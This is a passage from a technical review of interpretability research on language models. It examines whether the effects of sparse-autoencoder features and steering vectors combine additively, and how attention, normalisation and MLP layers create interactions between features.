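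This example is unfavourable to the additive formula because every interaction has the same sign, and in a real network many would probably cancel. But it shows that a low SAR doesn't guarantee that the formula is accurate for every combination of features. Random subsets keep about half of the features, so the fitted formula is most accurate for combinations of about that size. It can be much less accurate when a researcher ablates features one at a time from the full activation, because nearly all the features are then still present.

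### Features already present in the activation

The table gives the median first-order SAR over 1,000 prompts for each model and behaviour, at the layer used in the main experiments.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
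| Indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

An additive formula therefore accounts for about 92% to 98% of the variation in these settings. Fact recall was less additive than name repetition and verb agreement in all three models, but the order of the other behaviours varied between models.

Adding pair terms removed much of the remaining error. Ma and colleagues ranked the test subsets by predicted response and by true response. The average correlation between the two rankings, which they call rank fidelity, rose from 0.978 with the additive formula to 0.996 with the pairwise one, with gains in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. They also used each formula to pick the test subset with the highest predicted response. The true response to that subset was below the best available by an average of 2.7% of the full range with the additive formula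 and 0.5% with the pairwise one.

The pairwise formula might have fitted better only because it has many more coefficients. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms. The pairwise formula predicted the ranking better than the version with triple terms in all 18 combinations.

Both formulas did less well at predicting whether a subset would raise or lower the response relative to the original activation. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the additive formula got the direction wrong for 9% of test subsets and the pairwise formula for 5%. Predicting the direction depends on the prediction for all 16 features together, a subset that random sampling almost never includes. This may be why the formulas still get the direction wrong fairly often when their overall ranking is nearly perfect.

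### Comparison with rotated features

A low SAR might have nothing to do with the SAE. If the later layers responded almost linearly to changes of this size, any way of splitting the activation would look additive. Ma and colleagues tested this with the random rotations mentioned earlier. With three contributions u, v and w, one such rotation gives

(2u + 2v − w)/3, (2v + 2w − u)/3 and (2w + 2u − v)/3

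The rotated vectors still add up to u + v + w, but each contains a part of all three. Over random subsets, the rotation also preserves the average of the altered activations and their spread in every direction. This keeps the control fair, because the rotated vectors do not disturb the network more on average than the original ones.

The SAE features had a lower median SAR in all 18 combinations, but the gap varied widely. For verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 2.2% for SAE features and 12.0% for rotated ones. For number comparison in the same model, they were 6.5% and 6.6%, and the SAE features did better than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the SAE features did better on at least 92% of prompts.

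One possible explanation is that each feature's effect levels off as the feature gets stronger, but depends only on that feature. Switching such features fully on and off gives a perfectly additive response because it skips intermediate strengths. A rotated vector changes several features by fractional amounts, so the levelling off looks like an interaction. If so, the SAE directions separate parts of the activation that later layers also treat at least somewhat separately.

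### Dependence on the layer

The low residuals in the table come from fairly late layers. At the earliest layers tested, the first-order SAR was between 11% and 32%. In Mistral, the SAR for fact recall fell from 27% at layer 8 to 5.5% at layer 24. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the SAR for name repetition fell from 30% at layer 4 to 1.3% at layer 10. The pattern was less regular in Llama, where the SAR for name repetition rose from 20% at layer 8 to 26% at layer 27.

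Much of this trend probably comes from how much computation follows the intervention, since every attention, MLP and normalisation layer can add interactions. Ma and colleagues found that the SAR of rotated features also fell in eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer. The SAE features had lower residuals than the rotated features at every layer in these tests.

Pair terms also explain less of the first-order residual at early layers. In the same nine comparisons, they accounted for between 34% and 69% of it at the early layer, and between 71% and 86% at the late one. For circuits that start in early layers, both the additive and the pairwise formulas are less reliable than the main results suggest.

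### Adding 16 steering directions

Ma and colleagues also tested steering with 16 published SAE directions for Llama-3.1 8B. Earlier work had selected these directions because their strength correlated with correct answers. Each direction belongs to a different layer, from 12 to 30, and has a fixed published strength. The response g was the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

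The study measured 1,024 combinations of features, using half for fitting and half for testing. A first-order formula, which adds up the features' individual effects, left 0.64 of the variation unexplained. Adding pair terms reduced this to 0.39 and raised rank fidelity from 0.59 to 0.78. With more than a third of the variation still unexplained, the features would count as strongly interacting for most purposes.

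The first-order residual was 22% for engineering but 91% for physics and 92% for chemistry. Adding pair terms cut the chemistry residual to 57%, but it raised the law residual from 77% to 93% and also raised the residual in four other subjects. The best pairwise formula can never be worse than the best additive one, so these increases come from errors in estimating the pairwise formula's 137 coefficients from 512 measurements.

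Features may interact weakly when they are naturally present and strongly when someone adds them, because added directions can push an activation outside its normal range. But the steering experiment also differed from the others in ways that make effects less likely to add up. A direction added at layer 12 passes through later layers where other directions are added, while the 16 natural features were all at the same layer.

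Accuracy is also less additive than a token's score. Suppose the correct answer scores 3 points below the leading wrong answer, and two steering directions each raise the correct answer's score by 2. Their effects on the score add up to 4, which is enough to change the model's choice, but neither direction alone changes it. The gain in accuracy on that question therefore comes entirely from the interaction between the two directions. Averaging over 1,400 questions reduces this effect but may not remove it.

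The size of the total change also matters, because the SAR is a share of the variation. If the 16 directions changed accuracy only slightly, a residual of 0.64 could correspond to a few questions. A clean comparison would use natural and added features at the same layer, with the same measure of behaviour.

### How far the measurements reach

Including more features raises the residual. In the smaller model Gemma-3 1B, the first-order SAR for number comparison was 4.6% with the 6 strongest features and 8.7% with the 20 strongest. In the steering experiment, it rose from 0.26 with 6 directions to 0.79 with 20. An SAE may have 50 or more features active on one token, but the experiments on natural features changed only 16, at a single token. The others stayed fixed, so the experiments did not measure interactions among them.

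The estimates are also noisy. A smaller run with 16 steering directions gave a residual of 0.78, compared with 0.64 in the main experiment. For natural features, redrawing the random subsets typically changed a prompt's first-order SAR by about 14%, but rank fidelity by less than 1%. The finding that pair terms help is therefore much more reliable than the exact size of any residual.

The effects of features may not add up even when an SAE reconstructs the activation well. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Prompts with a higher SAR tended to have more errors in the additive predictions (correlations of 0.20 to 0.43), but reconstruction error had almost no relation to those errors (−0.11 to 0.03). A developer who chooses an SAE for its low reconstruction error would therefore learn little about whether its features' effects add up.

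### Ablating heads and biological features

Attention heads can combine even more simply. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) divided heads into those with a general role, those specific to a family of relations and those specific to one relation. A formula that added the effects of including or excluding each group explained 57.2% of the variation, and allowing for every possible interaction between the groups raised this only to 57.8%.

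The unexplained 42% is not a sign of strong interactions in this case. Three groups have only eight combinations, so a formula with all interaction terms can fit the average response to each combination exactly. The rest of the variation must come from something else, such as differences between prompts. But a formula fitted across many prompts can miss interactions that are positive on some prompts and negative on others. Ma and colleagues avoid this by fitting each prompt separately.

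The effects of features with related roles are less likely to add up. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated pairs of SAE features from the same biological pathway in a model trained on data from individual cells. The joint effect was typically 74% of the sum of the separate effects, and none of the 20 pairs had a joint effect larger than the sum. This redundancy was stronger in eight groups of three features. Most of these groups came from a single pathway, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated features.

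### Cases where steering vectors add

Most work on combined steering uses difference vectors rather than vectors from an SAE. Researchers take the average activation over responses that show a trait, such as nervousness, and subtract the average over responses that do not. Such a vector may contain many SAE features, so the effect of steering with it is only indirect evidence about them.

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of addition. They extracted vectors for ten personality traits and had another language model score the steered responses from 0 to 100. The table shows the results of adding the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" together, including the effect on a third trait, "careless". Each prediction is the baseline score plus the effects of each vector used alone.

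| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, predicted | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, measured | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

All three predictions are within 0.6 points. The result also shows that two vectors can overlap without their effects interacting. The nervous vector overlaps strongly with the careless vector (cosine similarity 0.60), and steering with the nervous vector makes responses more careless. This side effect is unwanted, but it adds to the other effects as predicted.

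In another, less conclusive experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied the "compassionate" one. The outgoing score changed by at most 1.2 points, which they took as evidence that the two are causally independent. A full test of additivity would also compare the effect of the compassionate vector with and without the outgoing one. Their single-vector results allow a rough comparison. Subtracting the compassionate vector lowered the compassion score by 19.0 points without the outgoing vector, but by only 5.7 points with it. If the two experiments are comparable, this is a large interaction. Adding the compassionate vector, however, raised the score by about 5 points with or without the outgoing vector.

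### Cases where they interfere

A few successful pairs may not be typical. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B by adding both steering vectors at the highest strength in their study. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed strong and neither score fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for that trait alone. Sixty-four pairs were constructive. In 67 pairs, one trait stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points, and in the other 40, both fell by that much.

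All 40 of these destructive pairs combined two traits that the model showed only weakly without steering. None of the 51 pairs that included a trait the model showed by default was destructive. A default trait does not depend on steering, so it can survive even if the other trait's vector disrupts the effect of its own vector.

These categories measure whether a combination is useful, not whether its effects add up. Suppose two vectors each raise their own trait by 60 points and lower the other's by 40. If the effects add exactly, applying both vectors raises each trait by 20 points. That is 40 points less than each vector raises its own trait alone, so Zeng and colleagues would still call the pair destructive. Opposed traits could easily behave like this. An experimenter looking for real interactions would have to record each vector's effect on both traits, as in the inventive and nervous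 example.

Interference also increases with the number of vectors. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions, emojis and archaic language. They combined up to four at once in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With two vectors, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four, most methods produced little or none of the intended style.

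Some of this decline would happen even if the effects added perfectly. Several of the methods average the vectors instead of summing them, so each vector has half its usual strength when there are two and a quarter when there are four. Dilution does not explain all of the decline, though, because one method applied each vector at full strength in its own layer, and the average score still fell by 27 points in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The text also became much less coherent, with average coherence scores of 41 and 48 out of 100.

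The choice of strengths may have contributed. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector to express its trait as strongly as possible while keeping coherence at 75 or above. Many vectors may therefore have been close to the point where the text starts to break down, and adding a second could push the activation past it. This would be a real failure of additivity, but it would depend on strength, and weaker vectors might combine better.

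Sometimes one trait dominates because its steering vector is longer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the lengths of steering vectors vary widely between traits and layers, and that which trait has the longest vector depends on the layer. If one vector is five times as long as another, their sum points mostly along the longer one. The activation still contains both vectors in full, so any imbalance in behaviour may come from poorly matched strengths rather than an interaction between the traits.

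### Whether perpendicular vectors add better

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that steering vectors combine well when they are close to perpendicular. They steered four Llama and Qwen models with vectors for output language, conciseness and a behaviour related to refusal, applying each at its own best layer and strength. The language and refusal-related vectors were almost perpendicular, and combining them worked better on average than asking for both behaviours in the prompt. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in later layers, and combining them usually worked less well than prompting, with results that varied more between languages.

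The comparison with prompting makes this evidence harder to interpret. Models readily follow an instruction to answer briefly in German, so it is hard for steering to outperform prompting on that task. Steering can outperform prompting more easily when instructions conflict with a model's refusal training, because models often don't follow those instructions. The language and conciseness vectors also overlapped mainly in later layers, whereas Kang and colleagues applied both vectors in earlier layers.

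Results for individual languages offer some further support. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal-related vector made language steering worse only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped with it most in later layers. Kang and colleagues call the link between overlap and interference a conjecture with preliminary support, and note that the relationship is not perfect.

Perpendicularity could plausibly help effects add, because perpendicular vectors cannot cancel or duplicate each other in the activation itself. But two perpendicular directions can still feed the same ReLU in a later layer, so their effects may not add. Effects can also add when vectors are not perpendicular, as they do for the overlapping nervous and careless vectors. Nearly perpendicular vectors are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so a small overlap may not distinguish combinations that work from combinations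 that don't.

Researchers also disagree about how close to orthogonal personality directions are. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one group that found the directions for five standard personality traits to be geometrically dependent, while Feng and colleagues describe theirs as approximately orthogonal. Some of Feng and colleagues' directions overlap a great deal, however, and those for "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine similarity of 0.75. To test whether single-trait directions are enough, the Jungian study extracts a separate direction for each combination of traits and measures how much of it the single-trait directions can explain.

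### Learning how to combine behaviours

Another option is to train a component specifically to combine behaviours. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained an artificial input token for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. They then trained an "and" token on pairs of behaviours. They tested Qwen3-8B on combinations of three that included behaviours not used to train the "and" token. The model satisfied all three requirements 33% of the time when the behaviour tokens simply followed one another, and about 60% of the time with the "and" token between them.

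The success rate for three behaviours together can be low even if they don't interact. A model that satisfied each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all three only 51% of the time. Without the "and" token, the success rate for comparable pairs was 62%. If the behaviours were independent and equally difficult, the rate for triples would be about 49%, well above the actual 33%. With the "and" token, the same calculation gives 67%, compared with the actual 60%. These figures are rough because the behaviours are not equally difficult, but they suggest that the trained token removes some of the interference, but not all of it.

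Radevski and colleagues also tried ordinary steering vectors, which satisfied fewer than 2% of pairs. This is weak evidence about additivity, because such vectors are poor at producing these behaviours even one at a time. But when three behaviour tokens followed one another without an "and" token, the success rates of the best and worst orders differed by 56 percentage points on average. A sum is the same in any order, so the effects of these tokens cannot simply add up.

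## Interactions built into attention, MLP and normalisation layers

Layers only add their outputs to the residual stream, so two features in it stay separate until a later component combines them. Attention layers multiply features at one token by features at another, MLP layers apply thresholds to sums of features, and normalisation divides every feature by the length of the whole activation vector. All three can make one feature's effect depend on other features.

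### Pairs of features in an attention score

An attention head turns each token's activation into two shorter vectors, a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key is a score that helps determine how much information the head moves from the earlier token to the later one.

Queries and keys are linear functions of the activations. Writing both activations as sums of SAE features therefore turns the score into a sum over pairs:

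S = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ f′ⱼ Mᵢⱼ + Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ + Σⱼ f′ⱼ qⱼ + c

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query token and f′ⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key token. The weight Mᵢⱼ depends only on the head and the two decoder directions, except in the many models that rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, where it also depends on the distance between the two tokens. The remaining terms come from the SAE's bias vector and its error. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this expansion query-key attribution.

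A feature's effect on the attention score depends on which other features are active. Suppose a query feature has a weight of 3 with one key feature and −2 with another. With each active feature at strength 1, the query feature raises the score by 3 if the first key feature is active, lowers it by 2 if the second is, and has little effect if neither is.

The score is still exactly pairwise, since no term contains three features. When a head compares two different tokens and one stays fixed, the score is additive in the other's features. Ma and colleagues measured SAR at a single token, so their figures leave out pairs of features on different tokens.

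Sparsity limits the number of pairs here too. With 50 features active at each token, only 2,500 pairs contribute to any one score.

### Competition between tokens

A head converts its scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

aₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σₘ exp(Sₘ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens that the head can attend to, so the weights add up to 1 and each weight depends on every other token's score. The exponential of a sum is a product, so contributions that add in the score multiply in the numerator.

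Suppose attention is split between two tokens. The first token's score is 0 without either of two features, and each feature adds 2. The table gives the first token's attention weight.

| Competing token's score | Neither feature | One feature | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

When the competing token's score is 3, one feature adds 0.22 to the attention weight and both together add 0.68, more than twice as much. When that score is 0, one feature adds 0.38 and both together add only 0.48. Whether the two features reinforce or partly duplicate each other therefore depends on a token that contains neither.

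Competition also lets a feature act by drawing attention away from something else. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give an invented example in which a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" suppresses it. They looked for such distractors in GPT-2 Small. For each output feature, they took the input feature that promoted it most, then checked whether another input feature received a higher attention score and suppressed the output feature. They found distractors for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. The estimate is rough because they checked only the strongest pair for each output feature. A researcher who labels features from examples that activate them strongly would easily miss these effects.

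Adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a large term in one score may have no effect if the other scores contain the same term. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace circuits by removing contributions until a head's attention to a chosen token falls below a threshold. Their earlier method used a linear approximation based on the scores, while the new one recalculates the softmax over all tokens. On the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object, the average circuit in Gemma 2 2B shrank from 688 components to 87. They also defined the candidate contributions more narrowly, so recalculating the softmax does not account for all of the reduction.

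### Feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied query-key attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Copying from an earlier match in this way is called induction. Kamath and colleagues asked why the relevant heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" rather than to another token.

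The attention scores combined two patterns, one favouring any name and one favouring the names of aunts and uncles. The second pattern depends on other heads, which copy information from the first "Aunt" onto "Sally". Those heads' scores came mostly from a "first name" feature on the query side paired with a "title preceding name" feature on the key side.

To test this account, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the score calculations of selected heads, about 3% to 10% of the total. The rest of the model still received the original features. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending.

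A similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model completes it with "Sue". Two pairs of features contributed separately to the attention score: a "Mary" feature on the query side with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides. Mismatched pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. A researcher can therefore study how each matched pair affects the score by itself, but can't do the same for each feature. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, since several other pairs also contributed.

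In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model answered "B", for 1945. In the relevant attention heads, a "correct answer" feature on the key side interacted with the bias on the query side and with features that mark a multiple-choice context. The interaction with the bias gives these heads a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, which the context features strengthen. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and report that the results supported this mechanism. They could not trace how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because SAE errors obscured the inputs.

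The clearest example of a feature without a fixed effect is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended more when the colour matched the fruit, and another when it did not. "Banana" with "yellow" raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, while "banana" with "red" did the opposite. Weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

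These attributions explain attention scores rather than attention weights. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores of competing tokens but have to search them by hand for the ones that matter.

### Later work on single heads

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used the same expansion to study heads over a wide range of text. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attention score came from a query feature for a sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after a similar sound. The head then copied information just as a head that matches identical words does.

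Another head attended to the odd one out in a set. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities overlapped slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applied its query and key matrices, the average was −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for foreign ones.

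The head from the multiple-choice example also changed how features overlap. Its key matrix mapped several "relevant content" features close together, although they were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. At least in these two heads, overlap between features in the residual stream was a poor guide to how they interacted.

An attention head's queries and keys have few dimensions, so superposition can also occur inside the head. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a single head to find a token by matching two independent properties. The head matched each component of each property separately when it had enough dimensions for both, but when it had too few, components of one property also interacted with components of the other.

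Lee and colleagues then studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which box contains the jam. Some heads use both the object's identity and its position in the list. Swapping either kind of information between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the score remained unexplained.

### Normalisation

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. A common method divides the activation by a number proportional to its length, then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. Other versions first subtract the average entry, but this step is linear, so it adds no interaction.

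Suppose an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds a perpendicular feature of length 5. The new length is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, so normalisation shrinks every other feature to 10/11.2 = 0.89 of its former size. The new feature weakens all the others even though it overlaps with none of them. If it had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the original activation, the factor would be 0.76. At −0.5, the activation would become shorter, and the other features would grow to 1.15 times their former size after normalisation.

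This coupling depends strongly on the size of the change. Adding a perpendicular feature of length 1 shrinks the others by 0.5%, while adding a steering vector of length 20 shrinks them by 55%. Normalisation is therefore one reason to expect strong steering to deviate more from additivity than ablating a typical feature does.

In physics, normalisation most closely resembles a mean-field interaction, in which each particle responds to the combined effect of all the others, like the average energy shift in Landau's theory. If the features are perpendicular, the squared length of the activation is the sum of their squared strengths, and normalisation rescales every feature according to that total. With 50 equally strong features, removing one raises the readings of the others by only about 1%.

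This comparison is an inference from the two formulas, and it has limits. Landau's interaction f depends on which two quasiparticles are involved, while normalisation rescales all features by the same factor, so a researcher needs to know only the activation's length to correct for it. The common factor can still change behaviour. Smaller queries give smaller attention scores, which usually spread attention more evenly, and a neuron with a fixed threshold may switch off when its input shrinks.

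Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate each feature's part in attention from the weights alone. Because this gives them no full activation to normalise, they normalise each decoder direction separately. Across 128 heads in Gemma 2 9B, this ranked features in nearly the same order as using no normalisation, with average correlations of about 0.88 to 0.98 at the layers tested. This agreement supports their rankings but does not measure how normalisation couples features, because neither version includes the other active features.

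### How attribution graphs make the links linear

Researchers can trace circuits more easily if each feature is a weighted sum of earlier ones. A transcoder is a sparse network that helps them trace circuits through MLP layers. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When transcoders replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers, its most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of a set of test prompts.

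To study a particular prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors, keeping them at the values they had on that prompt. Before its threshold, each feature t then has the value

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the total weight of all the linear paths from s to t. The sum also includes contributions from the input tokens and the errors. An attribution graph draws each product aₛwₛₜ as a link, so the links into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold.

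This additivity is built in, as it is in an SAE's decoder, so it is not evidence about the network. The weights wₛₜ can also change with the prompt, because they include the frozen attention weights and normalisation factors.

Interactions within the MLP layers remain in the features' thresholds, and can require additional features. Suppose a feature receives a separate contribution from each number in an addition problem, and should be active whenever the sum is 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above its threshold, at least one of the second two must be as well, so the feature will also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The transcoder instead has intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9.

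### What freezing hides

The Aunt Sally prompt shows the main drawback of freezing attention. An attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally", but does not show why the heads attended to the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues say that for many prompts this omission makes their graphs essentially useless. They also kept attention weights fixed when they changed features to test the graphs' predictions, so those tests could not detect effects that come from changes in those weights.

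Some features have large effects on an attention head's attention pattern. Liu and Deng used the weights to select features that should direct a head's attention to a small set of other features. Ablating a selected feature typically changed the head's attention about 100 times as much as ablating an unselected feature with a decoder vector of similar length. They did not measure how much these changes in attention affected the model's output.

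Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well their graphs predict the effects of changes in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. A broader test compared the effects of a change in the frozen model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the directions gradually diverged and the frozen model's effects became badly wrong in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors caused much of the error in size. This would make sense because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the frozen one does not.

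Kamath and colleagues added attention back to the graphs, showing which heads carry each link and why those heads attend where they do. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they used SAEs at every layer to keep each link short. But this made the links through MLP layers nonlinear, and those links might hold only for the prompt they studied.

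Researchers still commonly freeze attention and normalisation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes them to calculate exact direct effects, and acknowledges that these effects leave out any influence on attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to models that process both images and text.

### Bilinear layers

Researchers can read the interactions between features directly from the weights of a bilinear MLP layer. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (w · x)(v · x), with no activation function such as ReLU. A final matrix combines the hidden units into the output.

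If x is a sum of features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, the layer's output along any chosen direction is

y = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ fⱼ Bᵢⱼ

where

Bᵢⱼ = ½ Σₐ uₐ [(wₐ · dᵢ)(vₐ · dⱼ) + (wₐ · dⱼ)(vₐ · dᵢ)]

and uₐ is the contribution of hidden unit a to the chosen direction. Any SAE error or bias adds further terms of the same kind. The coefficients Bᵢⱼ are the same for every input, and no term involves three features. In a ReLU layer, by contrast, the interaction between two features can change with whatever else is active.

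Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature makes positive words more likely, and it is active when two kinds of input feature occur together: those for negations such as "not" and those that favour negative words. The coefficients within each kind were close to zero and those between the two kinds were large, so neither kind does much alone. They chose this example because it was clear, not because it was typical.

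For any single output, a change of variables removes the interactions. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, x₁x₂, so neither input has any effect when the other is zero. The same output is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

which adds the separate effects of two new quantities, the sum and the difference of the inputs. Pearce and colleagues use the general form of this method, an eigendecomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that contribute separately to the output. Each contribution still grows with the square of its strength, and a different output generally needs different directions. There may therefore be no single set of features that is independent for all outputs.

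Often only a few of these directions matter. In three bilinear language models, the two most important directions approximated most SAE output features with correlations above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. A few directions can therefore summarise many pairwise interactions, somewhat as a few Landau parameters describe f.

Reading interactions this way requires a model built with bilinear layers. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, such models performed as well as models with a more common type of MLP layer when trained for the same time, but slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

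Stacking bilinear layers also produces interactions among more than two features, because the second layer multiplies sums that already contain products of two features. Its output can include products of four features, and this maximum doubles with each further layer, reaching 64 after six layers even without attention or normalisation.

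## How the network responds when a feature is disturbed

Every layer after a disturbed feature can change the disturbance before it reaches the output. Small disturbances often fade over many layers, while larger ones suddenly take effect. Later components can also offset part of what an ablation removes, so the measured effect of ablating a feature includes the network's response to its loss.

### Activation plateaus

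Researchers study this response by moving gradually from one activation to another. They take two prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". They record the last token's activation in an early layer, which is A for the first prompt and B for the second. They then run the later layers on mixtures A + t(B − A), with t rising from 0 to 1. If those layers were linear, the final activation would move away from its original value at a steady rate.

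Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran this test on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For unrelated prompts, the final activation typically changed little at first, jumped near the middle, and then changed little again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. For prompts with similar meanings, the activation changed at a nearly constant rate, possibly because both prompts lay on the same plateau. The rate was also nearly constant in models with random weights, and the jumps became sharper with more training, so networks seem to learn their plateaus. The jumps were also sharper in larger models.

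In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. When they fixed the output of every MLP layer at its average along the path, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without normalisation had almost identical plateaus, although it was fine-tuned from a normalised model. Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump, so the threshold seems to build up from many milder nonlinear steps.

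The plateaus are not completely flat. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved GPT-2 Small activations, with a typical length of 56, towards other real activations. The final activation changed slowly and in proportion to the distance moved, up to an average distance of about 12, and then faster, with the steepest change at about 21. They also found that KL divergence, a common measure of change in the output probabilities, shows a threshold even when the disturbance comes right before the output, so a jump in KL divergence alone is weak evidence of a plateau.

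### Why small disturbances can mislead

Landau's theory becomes more accurate as excitations become smaller. A network's response to a small disturbance is also simple, but on a plateau it reveals little about the response to larger ones. Suppose the final activation moves by 0.5 for each unit of disturbance on the plateau, but a disturbance of 25 units crosses the jump and moves it by 40. Extrapolating from small disturbances would predict a change of only 12.5. Methods that find circuits with linear approximations have the same weakness, because they estimate a feature's full effect from the slope at the original activation.

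Near the jump, disturbances can also interact strongly. In the averages from GPT-2 Small, a disturbance of length 15 falls short of the steepest point, but two perpendicular disturbances of that length add up to one of length 21, which reaches it. Their joint effect could then be much larger than the sum of their separate effects, even though each appears to have little effect alone.

### Why computing in superposition needs error correction

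Plateaus may exist because networks need to remove interference. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute with overlapping features as well as storing them. In the basic task, the network receives many features, each either 0 or 1, with only a few active at once, and has to compute whether both features in each pair are active.

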